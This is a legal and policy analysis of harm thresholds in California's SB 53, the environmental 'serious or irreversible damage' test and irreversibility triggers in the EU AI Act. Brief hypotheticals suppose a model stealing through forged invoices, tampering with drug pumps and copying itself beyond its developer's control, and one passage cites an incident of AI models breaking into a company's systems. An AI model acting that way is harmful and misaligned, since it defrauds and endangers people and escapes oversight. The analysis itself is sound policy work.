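Suppose a frontier model, running with no meaningful human oversight, sends forged invoices to credit unions. Over eight months, it uses the same method to take $3 million from each of 400 credit unions, or $1.2 billion in total. Theft by false pretense is on SB 53's list of conduct. Under the July draft, the 400 thefts would almost certainly have counted as one scheme, and their combined harm would have met the threshold. Under the enacted text, a developer can argue that they were 400 separate incidents, each causing only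 0.3 percent of the required harm.

Harm to people can be split up in the same way. A model that tampers with drug pumps at 30 hospitals during one winter could seriously injure 60 people, but only two at each hospital. The developer might still have to report each case, because a loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person. The invoice thefts injure nobody, so they would not be reportable on that ground.

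The developer would not be certain to win the argument, because AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) does not define "incident". California's attorney general could reply that one model pursuing one goal by one method is a single incident, however many victims there are. But the draft bill included words that would have settled the matter, and courts sometimes treat the removal of words from a bill as a sign that the legislature rejected what they covered.

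SB 1047 partly avoided the problem. Its critical infrastructure provision covered damage from a "cyberattack or series of cyberattacks", so ten attacks on ten power companies, each causing $60 million in damage, could together have passed the $500 million threshold.

Some limit on combining injuries is reasonable, because without one the ordinary accidents of any popular product would eventually add up to a catastrophe. If 200 million people use a model and one user in 2 million is seriously injured each year with its help, the yearly total is 100. But the July wording would not have counted unrelated accidents together, since a scheme or course of conduct needs a common plan or pattern. The enacted rule therefore excludes more than it had to.

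This matters more for software than for a chemical plant, where an explosion happens in one place. Thousands of copies of a model may be running at once with the same flaw, so the damage could easily come as many small losses. A legislature could cover these losses by adding together all harm from the same cause within, say, 12 months.

### What the count leaves out

British officials score seven kinds of impact: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. They also consider how long the harm would last and how far it would spread. SB 53's numbers cover part of human welfare and part of the economy, and they don't account for how long the harm would last.

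The definition does not count loss of control as a harm in itself. Suppose a model copies itself to servers in several countries and its developer cannot find or delete the copies. The developer may never regain control of them, but nobody has died or been injured, and there may be no property damage. The escape counts only to the extent that it makes later deaths or damage foreseeable.

Harm to ecosystems mostly goes uncounted because nobody owns them. Suppose a microbe designed with a model's help kills every wild mussel in a river system. A mussel farm downstream could put a price on its dead stock, but nobody owns the wild mussels, so their deaths aren't a loss of property. If the species lived nowhere else, its extinction would add no more to the damage total than a die-off from which the population could recover.

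Damage to institutions is also hard to express in either number. An attack that corrupts a state's voter records might cost $20 million to repair, while voters' doubts about the election result could last for years. The UK Government added interference in democracy to its risk register in 2026 (*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, 2026), but SB 53's count has no equivalent.

The largest gap in dollars probably comes from economic loss other than property damage. If a cyberattack stops card payments for a week, shops might lose $6 billion in sales while the banks spend $50 million on ruined equipment. British officials would score the cost at level 4. Under SB 53, the developer could argue that only the $50 million counts. Under the July draft's wording, "damage to rights in money or property", it might have been easier to argue that the lost sales count, although they are not clearly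 a right in money either.

Counting the effects on essential services can change how a risk is ranked. In the 2026 register, the British government raised the failure of water supplies to level 5 after analysts found that these effects would be much worse than they had thought. The score might not have changed if they had counted only deaths and ruined pipes.

Britain's scale covers only acute risks, meaning events that call for an emergency response. The 2025 register lists biodiversity loss, disinformation and the effects of AI as chronic risks, which build up slowly. Officials assess these separately because ordinary estimates of probability and impact work less well for them. A state legislature that wanted to count harm from chronic risks could not copy a finished scale from this register.

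### The case for numbers

Numerical thresholds are still useful to a legislature despite these gaps. A developer who reads "more than 50 people" knows what size of disaster to plan for. Its safety team can take a scenario such as the release of a nerve agent in a railway station, estimate the number of victims, and compare the result with the statute. If the law instead uses a word like "grave", as SB 1047's residual clause does, the team has no figure to compare its estimate with. Two companies might read the word differently, and the more careful one would bear higher costs.

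Numbers also make proof easier once harm has happened. Coroners, hospitals and insurers keep records that neither the developer nor the state controls, so an outsider can check the total. Outside verification also matters elsewhere in SB 53. When California's Department of Technology reviews which companies and models the law covers, it must consider whether a company can tell in advance that it is covered, how complicated the question is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A death toll does well on the last two criteria.

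A company can measure the computing power used to train a model, but it can only forecast how many people the model might help to kill. Most of SB 53's duties therefore apply the numerical threshold to an estimate, and two honest experts could put the same risk at 20 deaths or 2,000. The threshold is fully useful only in reports made after a disaster. Even then, some disputes would remain, because the statute's definitions do not say what makes an injury serious or how to value stolen data.

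The last argument for a fixed number is that it limits official power, which protects developers from political pressure and the public from leniency. An attorney general cannot call an embarrassing chatbot failure a catastrophe if it hurt three people, or excuse a favored company whose model killed 80 in an attack that the statute covers. Any number will look arbitrary at the edge, where 50 deaths fall short and 51 do not, but drivers accept a similarly arbitrary speed limit because the alternative is to let each police officer decide what is too fast.

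The same restraint prevents an official from acting on a loss that everyone agrees is grave if the statute does not cover it. If the wild mussels go extinct and the farm's dead stock was worth $2 million, the attorney general cannot treat the extinction as more than a $2 million loss.

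## Applying the environmental test of serious or irreversible damage

The extinction of a wild mussel would add little to the harm SB 53 counts, but the environmental test of serious or irreversible damage covers it because extinction is permanent, whatever the species' market price. The test is normally part of the precautionary principle. Brian Preston, the chief judge of the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, traced the principle to West German environmental policy of the 1970s in a 2017 talk, *The Judicial Development of the Precautionary Principle*. By the early 1990s, governments had written the principle into treaties on hazardous waste, biodiversity and the climate.

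### Three versions of the wording

The most widely used version of the test is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, which governments adopted in 1992. The UN climate convention of the same year contains a very similar version in Article 3(3), and *The Precautionary Principle*, an article on energy and climate law, reproduces it. New South Wales put its version in the Protection of the Environment Administration Act 1991, and the state's planning law adopts that definition.

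| Text | The threat | What uncertainty does not excuse | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | "serious or irreversible damage" | Postponing "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation | States "shall" apply the approach, according to their capabilities |
| UN climate convention, Article 3(3) | "serious or irreversible damage" | Postponing precautionary measures | Countries "should" also act to anticipate, prevent or minimize the causes of climate change |
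| New South Wales, 1991 Act | "serious or irreversible environmental damage" | Postponing measures against environmental degradation | Leaves out "cost-effective", and adds that decision-makers should evaluate carefully and compare the risk-weighted consequences of their options |

All three texts use "or", and all three rule out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for not acting. Suppose a factory wants to discharge a new solvent into a lake that holds the world's only population of a certain fish. One laboratory study finds that the solvent stops the eggs from hatching, and another finds no effect. An official could still decide against limiting the discharge because the limit would cost too much or wouldn't work, but not merely because the two studies disagree.

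The texts leave much open, including how likely the damage must be, how much uncertainty is enough, and what an official should do once the principle applies. Courts have had to answer these questions, and Preston answered many of them in a dispute about a mobile phone base station.

### The base station in Cheltenham

Telstra, an Australian telephone company, wanted to build a base station to improve poor coverage in the suburb of Cheltenham. Some residents feared that its electromagnetic energy would damage their health, and Hornsby Shire Council refused permission. Telstra appealed to the Land and Environment Court, which decided *Telstra v Hornsby Shire Council* in March 2006, according to a case summary from the UN's environment programme, UNEP (2006).

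Preston held that the precautionary principle applies only if there is both a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and scientific uncertainty about that damage.

The threat condition is a risk trigger because it can be met before any damage happens. Australian courts have disagreed about how probable the damage must be. A South Australian court took "threat" to mean likelihood or probability, while the Supreme Court of Victoria accepted any risk that is not "far-fetched or fanciful", even an extremely unlikely one. A 1 in 5,000 chance of losing the lake's fish could count as a threat in Victoria but might not in South Australia. The Victorian reading is close to "foreseeable" in SB 53, though SB 53 also requires the risk to be material.

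To decide whether the threatened damage is bad enough, a court looks at eight factors:

- the area affected, from local to international
- the magnitude of the impacts on natural and human systems
- the perceived value of the threatened environment
- when the impacts would occur and how long they would last
- how complex and connected the impacts are
- whether people have available and acceptable means of managing them
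- the level of public concern, and whether it has a rational or scientific basis
- whether anyone could reverse the impacts and, if so, how long that would take and how difficult and expensive it would be

The last factor treats reversibility as a matter of degree. Pollution in a pond that volunteers could clean in a month is more reversible than pollution in an aquifer that would need 80 years of pumping, even though both could eventually recover. The factor also accounts for time and money, which the word "irreversible" alone does not. If neither is limited, almost any damage looks reversible.

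Reversibility therefore counts twice in the test. Under the statute, irreversible damage is enough even if it isn't serious. But Preston's eight factors form a single list for judging "seriousness or irreversibility", so permanence also helps to show that damage is serious. The factor on how long the impacts last comes close to counting permanence a third time. This does little harm, because a court doesn't add up points, but it makes the two alternatives harder to distinguish. Read literally, the statute covers any permanent damage, including the felling of a single common tree. A judge who works through all eight factors would probably find that the tree's low value and the small area affected outweigh the permanence of its loss.

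The base station did not meet the threat condition. Its emissions were far below the limits in the relevant health and safety standard, and the court found no substantial evidence that it would harm anyone's health or the character of the area. The residents' concern was genuine, but the court gave it little weight because it had no rational foundation. Preston allowed Telstra's appeal and granted consent with conditions. *Getting connected with the precautionary principle* (Bateman and Cashmere, 2006) advised the law firm's readers that a threat must rest on objective scientific evidence before anyone has to take precautions.

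A developer can also prevent the threat condition from being met by reducing the danger. In a later case in Victoria about logging in native forest, the court held that measures to protect threatened animals left no real threat of serious or irreversible damage.

This way of applying the test relies heavily on existing standards. If the experts who set an emission limit have underestimated the danger, a project that complies with the limit will probably not meet the threat condition, and the court will never consider uncertainty. This approach worked well for the base station because the evidence of harm was so weak. It would work less well for a new technology whose regulators have not yet agreed on a standard, or have based one on little data.

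### How much uncertainty is enough

Preston read the uncertainty condition as requiring considerable scientific uncertainty. Every project would meet the condition if it were read literally, because nobody ever has "full" scientific certainty about the environment. He tied the amount of uncertainty required to the harm, so the worse the potential damage, the less firm the evidence of it has to be. A court assesses how much evidence there is, what kind of uncertainty remains, and whether researchers could reduce it at a reasonable cost and within a reasonable time.

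The fear must also be scientifically plausible. Preston borrowed this requirement from the legal scholar Nicolas de Sadeleer, who would accept even a purely theoretical risk if it comes from a rigorous hypothesis and has the support of at least a minority of scientists. The study of the fish eggs would probably qualify, unlike an unsupported rumor about the solvent.

The principle therefore applies when the evidence goes beyond speculation but does not yet establish the danger. If scientists already know that the solvent kills the eggs and can calculate how often, officials should still act, but Preston calls that action preventive rather than precautionary because it responds to a known danger.

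### The burden of proof and the response

Once both conditions hold, the burden of proof shifts to the project's proponent. The decision-maker must assume the damage will occur unless the proponent shows that the threat doesn't exist or is negligible. Preston justified the shift on the ground that by the time someone proves a course of action harmful, it may be too late or too costly to change it. His reason is close to the economists' argument that keeping a choice open has value in itself.

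In the lake example, the company would have to produce evidence that its solvent is safe for the eggs, perhaps by paying for a larger study. If it couldn't, the official would assume that the fish was going to die out. The official would weigh that assumption alongside other considerations, such as the factory's jobs and taxes. The principle doesn't give it overriding weight, so the official could still approve the discharge.

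Any precaution should be proportionate to the threat. Preston held that the more significant and uncertain a threat is, the more caution is needed, but that officials should not aim for zero risk and should consider the cost of each extra precaution. The official at the lake might require the factory to treat its waste water, or to start with a tenth of the planned discharge while biologists count the hatching eggs.

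Preston's example was firefighting foam. Queensland's policy recommends that operators replace foams containing fluorinated compounds, which persist in the environment. It accepts foams with one group of these compounds, short-chain fluorotelomers, only where no other option is viable and operators release none of the foam directly into the environment. The policy is less strict about fluorine-free foams, which can also do harm, because the damage doesn't last as long. A spill of fluorine-free foam might kill more insects on the day than a spill of fluorinated foam, but the stream is more likely to recover from it.

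### Objections to the Telstra approach

The legal scholar Jacqueline Peel published the main critique of the decision in 2007, and Preston summarizes her argument and replies to it. Peel objected that judges should not treat the threat and the uncertainty as separate hurdles, because what people don't know about a danger is part of how dangerous it is. She also objected to the requirement of scientific plausibility because it leaves the public to bear risks that scientists have not yet studied, whatever the social worth of the activity behind them. The principle arose because conventional risk assessment had missed unexpected harms, and in her view the court's approach could miss them again.

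Preston based his answer mainly on the statute, which requires a threat of serious or irreversible damage and refers specifically to scientific certainty. He added that without a plausibility requirement, anyone could block a project by alleging a disaster, and the only possible precaution would be to ban it. Precautions can also do damage. In Cheltenham, a refusal would have left residents with poor reception when they needed to call an ambulance.

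Preston's answer is persuasive as an interpretation of the words, though he was defending his own judgment. It doesn't fully address Peel's point about novel risks. A court may be unable to tell a harm that nobody has studied from one that doesn't exist, because it has no evidence of either. A legislature could address this by requiring developers to study possible harms before the question of precaution arises.

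Peel's last objection was that assuming the damage will happen is too stark, and that an official should only compare the risks of the various options. Preston replied that officials could ignore the principle if it had no consequence once it applied. He also noted that a proponent need only show that a risk is negligible, not absent.

### The Gelorup road

The test can also depend on what kind of decision an official is making. In Western Australia, the state roads agency planned 10.5 kilometres of freeway through Gelorup, south of Bunbury. The work would clear about 80 hectares of habitat suitable for the critically endangered western ringtail possum and affect the home ranges of 73 possums located in surveys. An official acting for the federal environment minister approved the road in June 2022, subject to conditions. A volunteer group asked the courts to overturn the approval, arguing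 among other things that the official should have considered the precautionary principle separately for each threatened species and woodland on the route, not just for the possum.

In *Friends of the Gelorup Corridor Inc v Minister for the Environment* (2023), the group lost at trial and again before three appeal judges of the Federal Court of Australia. Two of the judges, Jackson and Kennett, wrote that the precautionary principle, as federal law words it, had "no direct application" to the approval. The wording concerns postponing a measure to prevent environmental degradation. Parliament had already taken such a measure, since the Act prohibits significant harm to threatened species unless the minister approves it. The minister decides whether to relax that prohibition, so neither granting nor refusing approval postpones a protective measure.

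The minister still had a statutory duty to "take account of" the principle. Jackson and Kennett read this as a duty to reason consistently with the principle, which does not require a separate finding for every species. They called the principle "a decisional rule concerning how evidence is to be acted upon", rather than a factor to weigh against others. The trial judge had compared it to the instruction that a jury must be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt, which sets how certain the jurors must be but is not evidence about the defendant.

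The possum case shows how such a rule works in practice. The roads agency believed that the displaced animals would move elsewhere and survive. The official accepted advice that an unknown proportion would die, and assumed there would be deaths. The official did not treat uncertainty about the number as a reason to favor the road, but that uncertainty did not prevent the road from going ahead.

The judgment has less authority on this point than its detail suggests. The third judge agreed that the group should lose, but decided on the facts and found it unnecessary to settle what the duty meant. In 2022 another federal judge had taken a stricter view in a case about preparatory works for a mine-waste dam in Tasmania, holding that the official should at least have considered whether the masked owl faced a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Jackson and Kennett preferred a different approach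 but did not suggest that his decision was wrong.

The Australian Parliament has since overhauled the federal Act through the *Environment Protection Reform Act 2025*, so the judgment interprets an earlier text. All the reforms were due to start by December 1, 2026, according to the Environmental Defenders Office guide *How the first four EPBC Standards work* (2026).

The Rio wording about postponing measures fits a system in which people may act until an official imposes a limit, because the official then has a measure to postpone. It fits badly where the law already forbids the activity and the official decides whether to allow it. The state AI laws do not require a license to release a model, so the Rio wording would suit a decision about adding a new safeguard to them, but a statute that licensed each release would need different wording.

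### When New South Wales must refuse

New South Wales also has a much firmer rule, which covers impacts that are serious "and" irreversible instead of serious "or" irreversible. Under its *Biodiversity Conservation Act 2016*, as it stood in October 2025, a council or other consent authority must refuse a development application if, in its opinion, the project is likely to have "serious and irreversible impacts on biodiversity values". The authority considers only the impacts that would remain after the developer's proposed measures to avoid or reduce them.

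The refusal matters because developers in the state can usually make up for such impacts by buying and retiring biodiversity credits, which pay for conservation work on other land. An ordinary developer can't get consent by buying credits if the impact is serious and irreversible. The rule therefore separates damage that a payment might offset from damage it can't, which is close to the distinction between compensable and non-compensable harm.

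The New South Wales regulation sets out four principles for identifying serious and irreversible impacts, all about the risk of extinction. *Guidance to assist a decision-maker to determine a serious and irreversible impact* (2019), from the state's planning and environment department (NSW DPIE), sets numerical thresholds for three of them. These broadly follow the criteria that the International Union for Conservation of Nature uses to classify species as critically endangered.

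| Principle | What put a species at risk under the 2019 guide |
|---|---|
| Rapid decline | A fall of at least 80 percent in 10 years or three generations, whichever is longer |
| Very small population | Fewer than 50 mature individuals, or fewer than 250 with a continuing decline that meets further criteria |
| Very limited range | Generally an occupied area of no more than 10 square kilometres, along with related signs such as few locations |
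| Unlikely to respond to management | No number. Examples include frogs under heavy threat from chytrid fungus, and plants that are sterile or mostly reproduce by cloning themselves |

The Megalong Valley bottlebrush, a shrub, qualified because its only known location covers 8 square kilometres. The guide also gave figures for ecological communities, such as a loss of at least 90 percent of their extent since 1750.

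An irreversibility trigger can therefore include numbers too, but they measure something different from the figures in the AI statutes. SB 53 uses the number of people an incident kills or injures, while the New South Wales guide used the number of plants or animals left. Losing 30 birds could wipe out a species with 45 left but would barely affect one with 2 million. The number left is a reasonable substitute for irreversibility because a small population is less able to recover. The guide also warned that a tiny population could die out after damage at one site but before conservation work at another brought any benefit.

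The department counted only populations within New South Wales. A plant with 40 mature specimens in the state would qualify even if thousands more grew across the border in Queensland and gardeners could in principle use them to reintroduce it. Whether a loss is irreversible therefore depends partly on the area a law considers. Drafters have to choose that area, just as SB 53's drafters had to choose what counts as a single incident.

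These figures determine which species are listed as at risk, which gives developers early warning. An accredited assessor then reports on the species, the measures to avoid harm and the likely effect on its survival locally, regionally and across the state. The consent authority forms its own opinion from that report, so the final decision depends on judgment rather than on the figures. It might conclude that a driveway at the edge of the bottlebrush's range would not make extinction any more likely, while a quarry in the middle would. Two councils could reach different conclusions about the same quarry.

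In May 2026, the state's environment department, NSW DCCEEW, announced a replacement for the 2019 guide in its *Biodiversity Offsets Scheme Update No. 47* (2026). The new guide, *Guidance on serious and irreversible impacts*, still applies the principles in the regulation and covers how a finding of serious and irreversible impact is separate from the offset requirements. A consultation draft from the same month, the NSW Government's *Biodiversity Conservation Amendment (Biodiversity Offsets Scheme) Regulation 2026* (2026), would require assessors to map the species at risk and show alternative layouts that avoid harming them.

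The duty to refuse has a large exception for projects that the state classes as State significant. The authority must consider any serious and irreversible impact of such a project and decide whether further measures could reduce it, but it may then approve the project. The minister can also exempt applications from the duty after a natural disaster or in exceptional circumstances. Suppose 12 houses and a State significant project would each destroy the last stand of the same shrub. The council would have to refuse the houses, but the state could approve the larger project. The rule is therefore stricter for ordinary development, which usually has less public benefit, than for the projects most likely to do large-scale damage.

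### "Or" and "and"

The two New South Wales tests differ by one word. The table shows how both phrases, in their ordinary meaning, apply to four hypothetical cases.

| Damage | "Serious or irreversible" | "Serious and irreversible" |
|---|---|---|
| A chemical spill kills most of the fish in a river, and the stock recovers in six years | Covered | Not covered |
| A builder destroys a small bed of common fossils | Covered on a literal reading, though a court might find it too minor | Not covered |
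| A dam floods the only valley where a plant grows | Covered | Covered |
| Roadworks muddy a stream for a week | Not covered | Not covered |

The fossil bed shows the main danger of "or" in "serious or irreversible damage". Nearly every building project permanently changes something, so a literal reading would cover far too much. Preston's list of factors avoids this by including the value of what is damaged and the extent of the damage, as well as its permanence. A drafter could get a similar result more explicitly by setting a minimum size for irreversible damage.

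The river shows the danger of a test that requires "serious and irreversible" damage, which leaves out very serious damage that will eventually heal. That wording also gives a developer a reason to argue that recovery is possible, however remote. If the fish needed 60 years to return instead of six, a company could still call the damage reversible, even though people who fish there might die before the stock recovered. Under "serious or irreversible", that argument would not help the company, because the damage would still be serious.

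The European Union's Environmental Crime Directive, 2024/1203, covers slow recovery by providing for a graver offense for some environmental damage that is irreversible or long-lasting. A prosecutor who can show that a polluted wetland will take decades to recover would not also have to prove that it will never do so. This helps in practice because proving permanence requires a forecast with no end date. The directive's "or" joins two measures of duration, while the Rio Declaration's joins a measure of severity to a measure of permanence. The EU offense depends on damage, so it works as an event trigger.

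New South Wales attaches a more severe consequence to its narrow test than to its broad one. When there is a threat of serious *or* irreversible damage, officials must not use uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. When a project is likely to have an impact that is serious *and* irreversible, they must usually refuse consent. The narrow test also requires stronger proof, because the impact must be "likely", while a "threat" can be a remote possibility. A duty to refuse every project that threatened any irreversible change would stop most construction.

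The same choice would arise in AI law. Adding "or irreversible" to the harm in SB 53's definition would broaden the law, while adding "and irreversible" would narrow it. Under the narrower definition, a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of equipment would no longer count if the victims could replace everything within a year.

### Care without prohibition

The precautionary principle limits the reasons an official may give for doing nothing, but it does not by itself forbid anything, even when the threatened damage is irreversible. An official who accepts that a project threatens permanent damage can still approve it for social or economic reasons, usually with conditions that make the damage smaller or less likely.

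The precautionary principle addresses only how planners reason about uncertain harm, so an outright limit has to come from other words in the law. New Zealand's Supreme Court found such a limit in 2014, in a case about the company New Zealand King Salmon. The national coastal policy required planners to protect outstanding natural areas of the coast from the adverse effects of development. Preston explains that the court treated this requirement as an environmental bottom line and held that planners had been wrong to balance it against economic benefits. The policy set a limit because it stated an outcome that planners had to achieve.

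Approval with conditions protects less well against irreversible damage, because a breach may halt work only after the damage is done. The Gelorup approval required the roads agency to submit an acceptable plan for offsetting the damage, and to stop work if it failed to do so in time. The Federal Court of Australia observed that any halt would come only after some months of work and might do little to prevent the harm. By then the agency might already have cleared the habitat, and the judges doubted that the minister would refuse to let work resume. They treated this as a question about the merits of the approval, which was not for them to decide. Construction was still going on when they heard the appeal.

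## AI rules that already refer to irreversible harm

Several AI rules outside the American statutes already refer to irreversibility, in one of three ways. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report one kind of incident only if the damage is irreversible. Other rules treat irreversibility as one factor that officials or companies consider when they judge how bad a risk is. Two AI companies have also used it to decide which dangers their safety teams would track.

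### A trigger in the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It dates from 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the definition of a "serious incident" in Article 3(49). An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

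- a death, or serious damage to someone's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to a national authority. A provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and high-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and running infrastructure. Unlike the American definitions, the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) sets no numerical threshold, so an incident that leads to a single death qualifies.

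The provider normally has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident is a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. A permanently wrecked water plant must therefore be reported sooner than a death. The report can warn other towns that run the same software.

This trigger is narrow because a disruption must be both serious and irreversible, so even a very large outage might not qualify. Suppose an AI system that balances a regional power grid makes a bad forecast and cuts off 4 million people for 30 hours. Engineers then restart the grid and find no damaged equipment. Because the disruption was reversed, the provider doesn't have to report it as an infrastructure disruption. The provider would still have to report a death if a home ventilator failed during the blackout, and spoiled stock might count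 as serious harm to property.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses the same phrase but also has a lower category. Under its definitions, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) reproduces, any disruption of critical infrastructure is an "AI incident", and a serious and irreversible one is a "serious AI incident". The repaired blackout would still be an incident under the OECD's scheme, but it would not have to be reported under the AI Act, which requires reports only of serious incidents.

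### How the Commission reads "irreversible"

The Act told the European Commission, the EU's executive, to issue guidance on reporting by August 2, 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and took comments until November 7, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). To decide whether a disruption is irreversible, the draft tells providers to consider whether it:

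- requires someone to rebuild physical infrastructure, or destroys specialized equipment that is not readily available
- contaminates water, soil or air
- loses or corrupts essential records, such as patient data, that nobody can reliably restore
- permanently disables a critical point in a network, such as a power substation, that would take years to repair or replace
- destroys a satellite whose replacement would typically take years

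On this reading, "irreversible" includes damage that is slow or difficult to repair. The loss of a substation counts, for example, even if the utility gets a new one after three years. The draft treats reversibility as a matter of time and difficulty, as Preston did in the Telstra case, but it sets no general time limit. The item on contamination mentions neither size nor duration, so its wording would cover a spill that a river flushes out in two days.

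The draft's list also shifts the focus from the service to the equipment. Suppose an AI malfunction burns out a substation and the utility reroutes the power within 40 minutes. Customers barely notice, but the substation will be out of use for three years. Under the draft's list, this points toward irreversibility, but the Act's test is whether the *disruption* is irreversible, and the disruption lasted no more than 40 minutes. The provider could also argue that such a short interruption wasn't serious. The 30-hour blackout, which hurt far more people, matches nothing on the list.

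Two days may be too short to find out whether damage is permanent. If a malfunction corrupts a hospital network's patient records, technicians might need a week to test the backups. Under the draft, a provider that doesn't yet know whether an incident is irreversible should submit an initial report. Similarly, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for inaction under the Rio Declaration. The draft's rule widens the reporting trigger in practice, because providers will report some serious disruptions that turn out to be reversible.

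For other kinds of harm, the draft treats reversibility as only one factor. A provider judging whether damage to property is serious should consider its permanence, along with the cost of repair, the property's cultural or historical significance and the effect on people's livelihoods. If an AI-controlled heating system ruins a medieval fresco, the permanence of the damage counts towards the harm being serious. For environmental damage, the draft uses a list of factors from the Environmental Crime Directive that includes duration and reversibility.

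### The exception for infrastructure

The AI Act's duty to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure may apply least to the systems it seems to have been written for. Under Article 73(9), some providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws only have to report breaches of fundamental-rights obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission reads this exception as covering AI used to run digital infrastructure, road traffic and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. It gives the example of a system that cuts power to low-income areas first during a shortage. On the Commission's reading, the provider would have to report that discrimination under the AI Act, but would not have to report under the Act if the same system permanently destroyed the grid.

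Authorities would still learn of the destruction through the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law. It requires operators of essential services to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption of the service, whether or not the damage is repairable. This older rule therefore applies more broadly than the AI Act's and requires faster reporting.

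The draft is inconsistent on this point. An earlier passage says that a disruption reported under NIS2 should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act if it is irreversible. The Act's exception also depends on whether the *provider* has equivalent duties, while the draft's version depends on the sector in which the system operates. A software company that sells a forecasting tool to a utility may have no duty of its own under NIS2. It would then have to report an irreversible disruption under the Act's wording, but not under the Commission's reading.

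The trigger has had little chance to apply. The National Law Review reports that the Omnibus postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Until then, providers of those systems will probably have few incidents to report under Article 73. Some will eventually report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, instead of a national authority, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

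### The same trigger for general-purpose models

Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets deadlines that define "without undue delay". Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission and the EU's AI Board accept it as an adequate way to show compliance, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The table compares the code's deadlines with those in Article 73.

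| Result of the incident | High-risk systems, Article 73 | General-purpose models, code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread | 15 days |

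Under the code, the deadline runs from when a company learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough, but the code has no similar rule for when it is unclear whether the disruption is irreversible. A company that still hopes on the second day to recover the hospital's records could argue that the two-day deadline doesn't apply yet.

The five-day deadline covers one irreversible event, the theft of a model's weights, without using the word "irreversible". The code lists the theft itself, so nobody has to prove that it is permanent, and unlike SB 53, the code doesn't require an injury. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face was reportable, though similar incidents may not be.

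### One factor among several

Article 7 of the AI Act lets the Commission add new uses to the list of high-risk AI. A new use must fall within an area already on the list, such as employment, and pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed. One of the 11 criteria the Commission weighs when comparing these risks is how far the system's outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available to correct it.

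Under the rest of that criterion, an outcome never counts as easy to correct or reverse if it harms people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If a bank's software wrongly refuses a loan because of the applicant's ethnicity, the outcome counts as hard to reverse even if the bank could approve the loan the next morning, because the refusal infringes a fundamental right. The Commission can add a use only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, so the harm from almost every candidate will count as hard to reverse, and the criterion will rarely help to distinguish between candidates.

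The rule can still lead the Commission to regulate a use. A company can't defend a risky use by promising to fix mistakes afterwards. If the Commission adds the use to the high-risk list, providers have to manage risks, check their data, keep logs and meet the list's other requirements. The rule also makes removal harder, because the Commission must consider the same criteria before it takes a use off the list.

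The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires signatories to identify the "systemic risks" of their models. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and have an impact that can spread widely. Six other characteristics help determine whether a risk is systemic, including whether its impact is "difficult or impossible to reverse". The code defines this as persistent changes that need "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate" or are permanent.

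This definition covers both slow recovery and no recovery, so there is no need to argue about whether a loss will last forever. The code lists speed separately, as the risk that harm happens faster than anyone can respond. It doesn't specify how much weight either characteristic has.

Every signatory must assess four risks, whatever their characteristics: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Irreversibility therefore matters mainly for the other risks the code suggests companies consider, such as harm to the environment, non-human welfare or democratic processes. A company could include the extinction of the wild mussel in its initial list of risks, and its permanence would be a reason to keep it there. The company would probably still remove it, because the loss of one species in one river is unlikely to have a significant impact on the EU market.

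If a company identifies a risk as systemic, it must test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and set criteria for an acceptable risk. It may not go ahead with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. But the measures on estimating and accepting risk don't mention irreversibility again. A company could identify a risk as systemic because the harm would be permanent, and then treat a six-month loss and a permanent one alike when it decides whether to release the model.

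The code's recitals, which help readers interpret the rest, have a similar effect. Under one recital in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories should resolve doubts about the list of characteristics by considering the probability and severity of harm. Another endorses the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. Under this recital, companies should consider how fast people are adopting models and how fast the technology is developing. Unlike the Rio Declaration, it doesn't require a threat of serious or irreversible damage, the test that usually accompanies this environmental principle.

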